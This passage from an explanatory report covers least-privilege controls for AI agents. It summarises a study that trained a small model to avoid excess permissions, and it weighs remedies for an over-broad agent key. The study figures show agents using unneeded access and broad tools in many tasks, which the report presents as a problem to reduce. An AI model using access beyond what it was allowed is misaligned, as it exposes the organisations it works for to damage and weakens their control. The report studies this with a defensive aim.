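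### Training agents to use less access

Training can make an agent less likely to use permissions it doesn't need. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (Tu and Tu, 2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on 1,500 practice tasks. For each task, the paper defined how much access was enough on six scales, including changing data, reading secrets and reaching outside systems. Software assessed each action before it ran and again afterwards based on its effects, and the model lost reward for exceeding the limit.

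Across 2,896 attempts at 500 new tasks, the share that succeeded safely rose from 64.4% to 98.5%. About nine-tenths of that gain came from completing more tasks rather than from using less access. Among completed attempts, the share with excess access still fell substantially, from 6.6% (132 of 1,996) to 0.8% (23 of 2,875).

These results probably overstate how well the method works. Tu and Tu trained the model three times and chose the best version using 206 of the same 500 tasks. On those 206, the chosen version succeeded safely 97.6% of the time, and the other two about 86%.

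The improvement also carried over poorly to the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, in which limited tools fail and broader ones are available. The model used broad tools unnecessarily in 45.2% of tasks before training and 45.0% after. An instruction to prefer limited tools reduced this to 41.2% for the original model and 37.9% for the trained one. After further training on 400 tasks, half modelled on the benchmark, the rate fell to 38.1% without the instruction and 26.7% with it. The training seems to help mainly when the practice tasks resemble the real ones.

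The training keeps working without anyone having to remember anything, but it doesn't reduce the key's permissions. If someone stole the support-ticket agent's key, the agent's training would make no difference. Tu and Tu likewise recommend adding training to permission checks and sandboxes, not replacing them with it.

### Would any of this have narrowed the administrator key?

The table shows how the remedies would have applied to the support-ticket agent if the company had set up each one before the developer's first afternoon, with permissions expiring after 90 days.

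| Remedy | What it would have caught | What it would have missed |
|---|---|---|
| Expiring permissions | The broad access, in the third month, while the developer still worked there | The first 90 days, and a hurried renewal of all 40 operations |
| Push protection | The key, if the developer had uploaded the configuration file and GitHub recognised the key | A file that stayed on the developer's computer, and the key's scope |
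| Release check | The missing end date and the 38 unneeded operations, before the pilot | The first afternoon, if the developer could paste in an existing key |
| Removal tests | The 38 unneeded operations | Anything, if nobody ran the tests or acted on them |
| Training | Some unnecessary actions by the agent | The key's scope, and any use of the key by a thief |

Push protection would probably have helped least, because the main problem was what the key allowed rather than where the developer kept it. Expiring permissions would have been the most reliable, since the developer would have had to renew the access or lose it. But with six people depending on the agent, the developer might still have renewed all 40 operations, because that would have been quicker than finding out which two the agent needed.

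If the company ran removal tests automatically shortly before each expiry date, the renewal form could already list the two necessary operations. Approving the narrow key would then take no more effort than approving the broad one. The third operation, for invoices, would have required a new approval under Microsoft's guidance, so the engineer would have had to explain the agent's purpose after all.

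### Do strict controls breed workarounds?

People who can't do their work with a control in place often work around it, as with the broader tokens that Railway's customers created or the personal account that a developer described to Krause and colleagues. A workaround can be worse than the original shortcut, because the company may not be able to see a key in a personal account. *It Should Be Easy but…* warns that leaks will remain common unless developers can manage secrets simply and quickly.

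Expiry dates could fail in a similar way. A company with 500 agent keys that all expire every 90 days would face about 2,000 renewals a year, or eight every working day. Whoever approved them would probably soon stop reading the details, as many developers do with approval prompts. If 450 of the keys had permissions narrow enough for automatic renewal, people would have to review only about 200 renewals a year, less than one per working day.

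The objection is strongest against controls that interrupt people often and give them no easy alternative, and much weaker against safer defaults, which most people never notice. Almost nobody overrode GitHub's old read-and-write default in their workflow files, and there is little reason to expect more resistance to a read-only default where jobs don't need write access. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions also protects customers who have never thought about the scope of their tokens.

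GitHub's figures suggest that defaults can help without making developers more careful. Pogorelec reports that between the second quarters of 2024 and 2026, the number of public uploads GitHub screened grew 2.84-fold and the number containing secrets grew 2.59-fold. The share containing secrets therefore fell about 9%, but GitHub found no statistically detectable trend. These counts seem to include uploads that GitHub blocked. If so, developers included secrets in about the same share of uploads as before, and push protection blocked some of those uploads.

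None of this shows how many incidents the remedies prevent. GitHub counts the keys it blocks, not the thefts that would have followed, and the studies of *Aletheia* and least-privilege training measured results only in test environments. GitHub could better estimate the number of incidents prevented by giving its new detector to a random selection of willing organisations before the rest, then comparing how many keys from each group attackers misused.
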